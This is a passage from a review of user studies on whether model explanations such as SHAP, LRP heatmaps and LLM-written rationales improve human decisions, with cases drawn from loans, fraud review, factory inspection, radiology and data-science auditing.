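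Before making any predictions, two-thirds of the participants had to decide whether to use the model for all 20 hours. Of those who had seen its curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a much larger effect. When they could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could not change the predictions at all.

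The remaining third always saw the predictions and could change them freely. Their average error was 100 bicycles, compared with 110 for people who could make limited changes and 128 for those who could make none. The improvement came mostly from getting people to use the model, since even this group was less accurate than the model alone.

People who had seen the curves had an average error of 109 bicycles, compared with 116 for those who had not. This difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed nearly 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. Participants also saw the curves before they knew they would have to choose, so they had little reason to study them. An officer who could look up an applicant on each curve while deciding might find them more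 useful.

### Concepts that users can correct

People can read and change the concept values that a concept-bottleneck network records about a case. The researchers who introduced these networks reported that predictions improved when a program replaced wrong concept values with right ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had people make the corrections instead.

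Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions with the help of a network that was right about seven of them. They could see concepts such as "plaque" and "scale", and move a slider to correct each one. Seven of the doctors made 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the network's diagnosis. The changes generally improved the accuracy of the concepts or left it unchanged, but they did not make the diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues conclude that the network weighted the concepts differently from the doctors, so correcting a sign that seemed decisive to a doctor could have little effect on the network's diagnosis.

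The doctors who made changes were right in 78.6% of cases, and those who made none were right in 78.0%. These figures cannot show whether the display helped, because the study had so few doctors and no group that worked without the concepts.

In the second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with a network that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards. Showing players the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate network, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. This is weak evidence that seeing a model's workings can improve decisions, because the researchers ran many comparisons and this one only just reached statistical significance.

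Being able to correct the concepts brought no further significant gain. Players who used the sliders agreed with the network more often, and the researchers suspect that some began to trust it too much. But players chose when to use the sliders, so the games in which they did may already have differed from the others.

### Stakes, practice and knowledge of the field

No participant in these studies faced the real-world consequences of a bad decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of the prices they gave. People might study a model more carefully if they had more at stake, although the curves in the bicycle study had no clear benefit even with a bonus. A loan officer who has to defend a refusal to an applicant has a stronger reason to understand the model than a participant who might lose part of £5.

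The participants also had little practice. Most sessions lasted less than an hour, while a loan officer might use the same table for years and learn where it goes wrong. However, participants in the apartment experiments were shown the true prices during practice, which made the model's errors easy to see. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its officers could use a table for a long time without learning much about its mistakes.

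Most participants could make little use of professional knowledge. Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced outcomes such as "poisonous" with labels such as "Type 1" so that people could not rely on what they already knew. The dermatologists and the people in Bell and colleagues' study were exceptions because they judged cases from their own fields, although the teachers had never met the students. Technical training does not guarantee that people will use transparent models well. Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists over-trusted and misused software for reading GAMs.

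Knowledge of the field matters most for Rudin's argument that people can combine a readable model with facts it leaves out. The apartment experiments partly tested this, because people with the two-input model could see six facts that it ignored. Their average error was $233,000 with visible weights and $232,000 with hidden ones, so seeing the weights did not help them use the other facts. But those facts were of little use for prediction, since the eight-input model was hardly more accurate than the two-input one. A fairer test would give loan officers an omitted fact that changes the risk substantially, such as a recent job loss, and check whether they adjust the score by about the right amount.

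## Experiments in which people use relevance explanations

Researchers have tested relevance explanations on people far more often than they have tested readable models. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis, averages the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In these studies, people made decisions with known right answers. Some had no help, some saw an AI system's predictions, and some saw predictions with explanations.

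### The average effect

Five extra right answers in a hundred mean more in a task where everyone scores about the same than in one where scores vary widely. Haag therefore expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference:

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies from person to person, was 11.5 percentage points in a 2026 experiment on used-car prices. The last column below uses that figure to convert the averages back into accuracy.

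| AI with explanations, compared with | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval | Approximate gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 6.0 points |
| AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.0 point |
| AI alone, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.6 points |
| AI alone, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 3.2 points |
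| AI alone, feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.3 points |
| AI alone, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.8 points |
| AI alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 points |

Most of the benefit came from the predictions, and explanations added about one correct answer in a hundred. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person with predictions alone only about 52.5% of the time.

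Even this small gain may be an overestimate. A study had a higher risk of bias if, for example, its researchers did not say how they assigned people to groups, or dropped many participants from the analysis. In the low-risk studies, the effect was 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant.

Feature attribution, which includes relevance scores such as SHAP and LRP, had a small but significant effect. However, the effects of feature attribution, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly, so this result is no reason to prefer relevance scores to the other two.

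Small effects seem to be typical, although an average near zero could also hide large benefits in some tasks and large harms in others. Without five unusual results, the average hardly moved (0.10) and most of the variation between studies disappeared. Haag does describe an investment task in which explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

In an earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) also found no effect of explanations beyond that of predictions alone, though their analysis covered only nine articles.

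These results are not enough to choose between a neural network with relevance scores and a scoring table. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so Haag could not compare these explanations with interpretable models. Haag's analysis also excludes tasks in which people estimate an amount, such as those in the apartment-price experiments.

### Predicting a network from its heatmaps

Haag also excluded studies that asked people to predict a model's output, a common test of understanding. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues ran such a study with LRP heatmaps in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Their 64 participants had a technical background, but not necessarily in machine learning. The network, a version of VGG-16, recognised 20 kinds of object in photographs.

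Participants predicted whether the network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. With each photograph, the researchers showed 12 similar ones and the network's answers for them. The network had found the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and reported one that was not there in the other three. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph in question. Each correct prediction earned £0.50.

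People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%. The difference was less than one photograph in 14 and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71.4%, although participants could not have known that.

People also overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right 67.3% of the time when the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time. With heatmaps, people correctly predicted 49.2% of its false alarms and 43.8% of its misses, which is no better than tossing a coin. The study's averages imply about 45% and 30% without heatmaps, so the maps may have helped mostly with misses, but the researchers warn that their design does not allow firm conclusions about different kinds of mistake.

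The heatmaps changed what people noticed. The researchers asked participants which features the network responded to. Among people who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of answers named things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among people who did not. This focus could be a disadvantage when the network fails because a photograph is dark or blurred, which a heatmap cannot show.

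The heatmaps may have been part of the problem. They were computed with the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which lost the information about later layers when Sixt and colleagues tested it. It is therefore unclear whether people misread good heatmaps or correctly read poor ones.

Explanations can be more useful when a network has one obvious fault. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ribeiro and co-authors with a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the network less after they saw explanations of its predictions. However, the network had only two possible answers, and its flaw was easy to recognise.

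Heatmaps have also done little to help people classify pictures themselves. Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found them no more effective than showing people the most similar training photographs. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI on its own. Nguyen also found that the usual computer tests of heatmaps poorly predicted how well people performed with them. A bank that chose LRP for its results in deletion tests would still not know whether it helped loan officers.

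Later studies have found much the same. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Some found benefits, but more found no effect, and it was not unusual for people to do worse with the maps. A recurring problem was that people took a map as a sign that the AI was correct, and so agreed with wrong or uncertain predictions.

### More agreement with right and wrong predictions

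Suppose a model is right in a share q of cases. A person agrees with it in a share a of the cases it gets right and a share b of the cases it gets wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, the person's accuracy is

accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − b)

A good explanation would raise a and lower b. If it raises both by the same amount d instead, accuracy changes by

q·d − (1 − q)·d = (2q − 1)·d

For example, suppose agreement with the model rises by six percentage points. Accuracy rises by three points if the model is right 75% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls if it is right less often. Any gain comes from following a good model more often, but *over-reliance* (following the model when it is wrong) also increases.

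Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants had all bought or valued used cars, but none did so professionally. Each judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The advice was right for three-quarters of the cars. Half the participants also read short explanations that GPT-5.1 had written.

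| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Right decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Explanations improved accuracy by about three percentage points because people followed correct advice more often. They also followed wrong advice slightly more often, which could be chance, but there was no sign that explanations helped them catch mistakes. Participants would have done even better by always following the advice, which was right 75% of the time. They overruled it in 30.5% of their decisions, and it was right in about two-thirds of those cases.

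Some participants also saw the model's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions matched, people followed the overall advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that matching conclusions were no more likely to be right. When the conclusions conflicted, people's decisions did not change detectably.

### Explanations written to persuade

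Relevance scores at least come from the model's computation. A language model can write a convincing argument for a prediction, right or wrong, and the argument may not describe how the prediction was made. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of making such text more persuasive.

The 320 participants each judged 20 cases, predicting either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

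Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from people following wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. The extremely persuasive explanations raised agreement less than the neutral ones, possibly because people found them unconvincing, and they also slowed people down.

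Among participants who saw only predictions, 30% were more accurate than the AI. The share was 22.5% with persuasive explanations and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones, although the differences could be due to chance. The experiment gives a lender no reason to expect that replacing a relevance chart with fluent prose would improve decisions.

### Trust, responsibility and changing a right answer

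In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues counted how often AI advice led people to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and from a wrong answer to a right one. Counting switches separates the harm done by wrong advice from mistakes people might have made anyway. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and about half of them saw a SHAP chart with the AI's advice. The model was very accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until the advice was right only half the time.

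Participants made an average of 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones, so the advice lowered the average score by about 0.4 right answers out of 12. In a questionnaire afterwards, those who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. Participants who held either belief more strongly tended to make more harmful switches. Among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches, perhaps because some of them had used the explanations to find mistakes. Overall, however, those who found the AI more transparent tended to make more harmful switches.

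The evidence that the charts caused harm is weak. The researchers controlled who saw a chart, but not how much each person already trusted AI. That trust may have led people both to rate the model as transparent and to follow its advice. Seeing a chart correlated only weakly with harmful switches (0.105), which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The model was also unusually inaccurate, giving wrong advice half the time.

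Matschak and colleagues recommend asking people to record their own answer before they see the explanation. This makes harmful changes of answer easier to detect but may not prevent them, since participants in their study changed judgements they had already formed. According to Mishra and colleagues, measures that force people to think before they accept advice can reduce over-reliance but require more effort.

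### An experiment with loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, gave 288 people, most with little or no experience of lending, a task much like a loan officer's. Each practised on eight applications and learned the right answers, then approved or refused eight more for a bonus of 12 pence per right decision. Some participants had help from a random forest model and were shown that it had been right in about 83% of test cases, but the researchers had picked applications for which it was right only five times out of eight.

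One group worked without AI, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its test accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this and one kind of explanation:

- three similar applicants
- a SHAP chart
- an if-then rule
- three counterfactuals, which were altered versions of the application

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to lead to the most accurate decisions. Its estimated effect was positive (p = 0.035) but not significant at their threshold of 0.01, which they had set low because they were testing several hypotheses. The effect of counterfactuals was not significant either (p = 0.015). The paper compared both with a group that had no AI, so these results do not separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction.

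When the model stated high confidence in a prediction, the odds that people would agree with it rose by a factor of about 3.4. In this set of loan applications, however, two of the four confident predictions were right, compared with three of the four unconfident ones. People therefore relied more on the less accurate predictions.

Exploratory analyses suggested that counterfactuals did help. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions. But by their estimates, counterfactuals made almost no difference for the loans the model got right, and multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 for the loans it got wrong. People had to reject those wrong predictions to decide correctly, so counterfactuals may instead have reduced over-reliance. Another experiment would have to confirm this, because it rests on three wrong predictions and one of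 many comparisons, and counterfactuals had no benefit on average in the 2026 meta-analysis.

### When explanations help

Software calculates an explanation from the facts of a case and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who had both, and knew exactly how they related to the outcome, would gain nothing from a chart. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this:

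R(facts, prediction, explanation) = R(facts, prediction)

Here R is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If a loan officer has the applicant's whole file, a relevance chart can help only by showing something the officer has overlooked or misjudged.

An organisation can therefore estimate how much explanations could improve decisions before it tests any. It records the decisions people make without explanations and calculates the best result someone could achieve knowing only those decisions. An explanation might help if the facts of the cases would allow a much better result. Otherwise, even a perfect explanation would make little difference.

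Guo and colleagues applied this idea to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in the other, whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The table shows how explanations changed accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of relevant words | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 points |
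| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 points |
| Positive book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 point |
| Positive beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 points |

When people tried to spot fake reviews without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what the text could in principle reveal, so explanations had a lot of room to help. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's decisions did not already reflect.

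But missing information cannot fully explain the gains on fake reviews, because highlighting random words also raised accuracy by seven points. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that, in the same study, highlighting made people trust the predictions more even when the words were random. Following a good model more often raises accuracy. The real heatmap was only three points better than the random one, and the margins of error overlap, so the choice of words may have contributed little.

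Marusich and colleagues cite an exception, a 2024 experiment in which explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking task at an art festival. Many visitors probably knew little about mushrooms, so they could learn from the explanations.

Another theory is that explanations help when they make a prediction easy to check. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. Finding the way out of a maze, for example, can take several minutes, but anyone can trace a suggested route in seconds and see whether it runs into a wall.

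Loan predictions are harder to check. An officer can quickly read "years in job: +3", but still has to assess the whole application to decide whether the applicant will repay. A chart can at least make it quicker to check the most influential entries for errors.

Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation has to make predictions verifiable. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong about self-employed applicants would not let an officer verify any single prediction, but it could prompt them to rely more on their own knowledge. They seem right, and such a warning might help the officer more than another relevance chart. The bank would first have to find out where its model goes wrong.

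### What people say about explanations

People often like explanations that do not change their decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and co-authors, who used a language model to turn SHAP scores into short narratives. Members of the public found the narratives more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. The narratives greatly improved their understanding of the model's reasoning but did not affect how often they agreed with the model.

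In the loan experiment, people ranked explanations as more important to their decisions than the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy. They found counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP chart, although only counterfactuals showed even tentative signs of helping them reject wrong predictions. A bank that chose whichever of the two its officers found clearer would probably pick the chart.

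People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. In the cat and horse experiment, people with heatmaps predicted the network's answers slightly better than people without them, but were no more confident. A bank could test its charts on past loans whose outcomes it knows, including many that the model got wrong. It could give the charts to only some of its loan officers, then compare how often each group followed the model's right and wrong predictions.

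## Studies of professionals at work

Most participants in the experiments on apartments, used cars and loans were doing the task for the first time. A fraud analyst or a radiologist has done their task thousands of times and might notice when an explanation makes no sense. Few researchers have tested this, partly because an employer has to lend them staff and real data. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model sort 617 papers on explainability from leading machine-learning conferences. Only about one in nine reported a study with users of any kind.

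### Fraud analysts with half-fraudulent data

An online retailer uses a random forest with 111 inputs to give every payment a fraud risk score. Its system approves low-risk payments, declines high-risk ones and sends doubtful ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review 1,300 of the doubtful payments.

The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the shipping address and the customer's history. In the second stage they also saw the risk score. In the third they saw the score and a list of the six inputs that had affected it most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a method designed for decision trees.

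| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were a quarter faster with the score but were right only about half the time. Jesus and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have been low because the model was uncertain about all of these payments. Accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The stages also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

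The three methods gave the analysts quite different lists of inputs. TreeInterpreter's lists included 107 of the 111 inputs overall and SHAP's included 89, but their lists for the same payment shared only about half their inputs. LIME's lists included just 34 inputs overall, and one of these appeared in almost 90% of the lists. The analysts rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because a list that hardly changes between payments is little help in judging a particular one.

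The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real queue. Analysts who expect the usual rate may approve too many payments in such a sample, and those in the study caught only 36% of the fraud when they saw the payment details alone.

### The same analysts with a realistic fraud rate

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, tested the same three analysts again on new payments, 15% of them fraudulent, with 500 payments for each version of the display. The analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally do at work. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed inputs at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the payment's time stamp.

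They also measured mistakes in money:

revenue lost = losses from wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

The researchers used the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts to estimate the cost of each kind of error. The costs are proportional to the payment. Blocking an honest $100 payment costs the retailer $80 on average. Half of these customers do not pay another way, which accounts for $50. A tenth never return, and each of them would have spent another $300, which accounts for the other $30. Missing a $100 fraud costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a charge and may attract more fraud.

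| Shown with the payment details | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% | 38.7% |
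| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% | 29.9% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. Most of the time saved came from fewer referrals to senior colleagues, which the researchers counted as ten minutes each. The referral rate fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

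The explanations brought no further improvement. None of them significantly changed accuracy or revenue, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per payment.

LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and the largest loss of revenue. The difference in revenue could be due to chance, but accuracy can rise while revenue falls. When 15% of payments are fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would be 85% accurate, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. With LIME, the analysts approved more payments and caught less of the fraud than they did with the score alone.

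The fraud rate can change which display gives the highest accuracy. If the analysts in the 2021 study had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of honest payments in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score and 79% with SHAP. SHAP would then have ranked above the details instead of below them. The fraud rate doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. Chance may have contributed, because the 2021 comparison used only 200 payments for each display and gave p = 0.08. Amarasinghe and colleagues also say the 2021 study found a significant gain from explanations, whereas Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain over the score alone.

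Three people at one retailer are a small basis for a general conclusion, although they were the partner organisation's entire fraud staff. They got no feedback on their decisions, so they could not learn when an explanation was worth reading. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described working faster by ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked them. The analysts wanted the software to show the relevant details in one window, without scrolling, and to show how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments.

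### Heatmaps in a factory and in radiology

Explanations did much better in a Siemens factory in Switzerland. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers there, who averaged almost 14 years' experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Each photograph appeared beside a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from a neural network. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the network detected possible defects.

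The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. Because most boards and X-rays were normal, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (share of normal cases passed + share of abnormal cases caught)

Someone who passed every board would have an ordinary accuracy of 86% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

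| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

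Workers with heatmaps missed an average of about two of the 28 defective boards, while those without them missed about five. The heatmaps did not slow the workers down. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps exceeded the network's balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Few participants in other experiments with explanations have outperformed the model assisting them.

With heatmaps, the radiologists caught no more lesions but raised fewer false alarms, about 10 among the 43 normal X-rays compared with about 14 without them. They also agreed more often with the network's predictions, both right and wrong, as people did in the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1. Only the experts in the factory overruled more wrong predictions when they had heatmaps, although Senoner and colleagues draw this conclusion about experts in general.

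Neither experiment included fake heatmaps, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from marking the right places. In the study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words also raised accuracy. But it seems unlikely that random marks could have helped the factory workers overrule 97% of the network's mistakes without taking longer.

### Why a marked spot is easier to use than a marked column

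A quality score of 40 indicates that a board may be defective, but the worker still has to find the defect. The heatmap narrows the search to one spot, which the worker can compare with the same spot on the faultless board. One look is usually enough to tell whether a component is missing, which means the board is defective, or the heatmap has marked a speck of dust, in which case the worker can overrule the network.

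A fraud analyst learns little from the line "billing and shipping addresses differ". Both addresses are already on the screen, and a difference doesn't settle whether the payment is fraudulent, because honest customers send gifts. The analyst still has to weigh this fact against all the others. A loan officer who reads "years in job: −3" has the same problem.

Chest X-rays fall somewhere in between. A heatmap shows the radiologist where a shadow is, but the shadow may be ambiguous, and the radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with.

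This account fits the theory that explanations help when they make a prediction easy to check, but no trial has tested it by giving the same people both kinds of task. The models also differed. The factory network was highly accurate, so workers gained from following it more often, whereas the fraud model's predictions were uncertain for every payment the analysts saw.

Professional knowledge seems to explain less of the difference. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of circuit boards. Heatmaps raised these workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the professionals. Most of the benefit evidently came from knowing where to look.

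Heatmaps do not always help with images either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI system's predictions, and 88.5% when they also had saliency heatmaps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmaps was not statistically significant. The study was one of eight, about one in six of those reviewed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

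### Clinicians given a biased model

A heatmap could also protect people from a faulty model by showing that the model relies on the wrong part of an image. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI system's predictions. For 226 participants, chosen at random, the predictions came with heatmaps on the patients' chest X-rays.

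Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that level.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

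The harm from the biased models far outweighed the benefit from the standard ones. Heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, and that gain could be due to chance. Yet the fault was visible in the heatmaps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

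To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to recognise that the marked area has nothing to do with pneumonia, infer that the model is unreliable for this patient, and set its prediction aside. A factory worker needs only the first step, because if nothing is wrong at the marked spot, there is no visible reason to reject the board. Jabbour made a similar point in the University of Michigan's account of the study, saying that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it indicates about the model.

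This matters for any organisation that relies on explanations as a safeguard. A developer who looked at many of these heatmaps together might have noticed the pattern of low bone density in old patients, but a clinician who sees six cases, only some of them from a biased model, is unlikely to notice it.

### Child-welfare screeners with a linear model

All these trials used black-box models. Amarasinghe and colleagues list interpretable models among the options that researchers still need to test on fraud analysts. In the Sibyl project, researchers used an interpretable model with child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. The screeners saw a linear model's risk score for a child and how much each fact about the case contributed to it.

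In a linear model, an earlier report to the agency adds the same number of points in every case, so the screener does not have to worry about hidden interactions like the one in the loan network.

A list of contributions looks much the same whether or not the model behind it is linear, so screeners who see only the list benefit from a linear model only if they know that its weights are the same in every case. Some contributions can also come from suppressor variables, and the list does not show what causes harm to children.

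Measuring whether such a display improves decisions would be harder in child-welfare screening than in a factory. The agency may never learn that a child was in danger if a screener dismisses the report, and an investigation can itself change what happens to the family.

### Data scientists who misread the charts

Somebody has to check a model before its explanations reach an analyst or a screener. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how well data scientists do this by watching 11 of them at a large technology company explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM, with a curve for each input, and five used boosted decision trees with SHAP charts.

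The researchers planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average. The model therefore predicted a sudden jump in income at 38, which appeared as a spike in the charts. Only four of the 11 data scientists remarked on it. One who had the GAM noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." Only one participant questioned a column that listed federal employees under three different names. On average, the participants found two or three of six problems, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

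The GAM made the fault visible, as its supporters would expect, but several participants still trusted the charts because the software was popular. One did not clearly understand what SHAP values were but assumed that the developers showed them for a reason.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and models. Only 5.6% accurately described what the scores represented on the charts of single cases, and only 1.9% did so for the other charts. About half did not understand the charts at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

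People with the GAM answered questions about the charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and found the task less demanding. This is some of the best direct evidence that professionals understand an interpretable model more easily than a black box with relevance scores. However, the two software packages draw their charts differently, which may explain part of the advantage. The study did not measure whether either group made better decisions with the model.

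Some participants saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants found the model less reasonable, and the drop in confidence was clearer with the GAM. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the charts, or to judge the model unready for use. Across the survey, about two-thirds of people thought the model was ready.

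### Experts who ignore charts and novices who rely on them

More experienced participants in that survey read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of experience more closely in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watching 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

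The experts began with the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses, then occasionally used SHAP to check them. The novices moved quickly to the SHAP charts and based their account of the data on them. They tended to regard the charts as more accurate than their own intuition, and seldom used any other method to check their conclusions. Several experts, however, blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and so ignored a tool that could have shown them those problems.

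On a ten-question test at the end, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to style rather than ability, because the novices studied every chart while the experts skimmed. The questions were also mainly about what the charts showed, so careful reading would help more than doubting the charts.

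Some participants were still confused about basic points after careful reading. One expert who had read the tutorial still wondered whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope. A SHAP value is one feature's share of the difference between a prediction and the baseline. One novice wrongly recalled from a chart that men had been more likely to survive, while another correctly read that women had.

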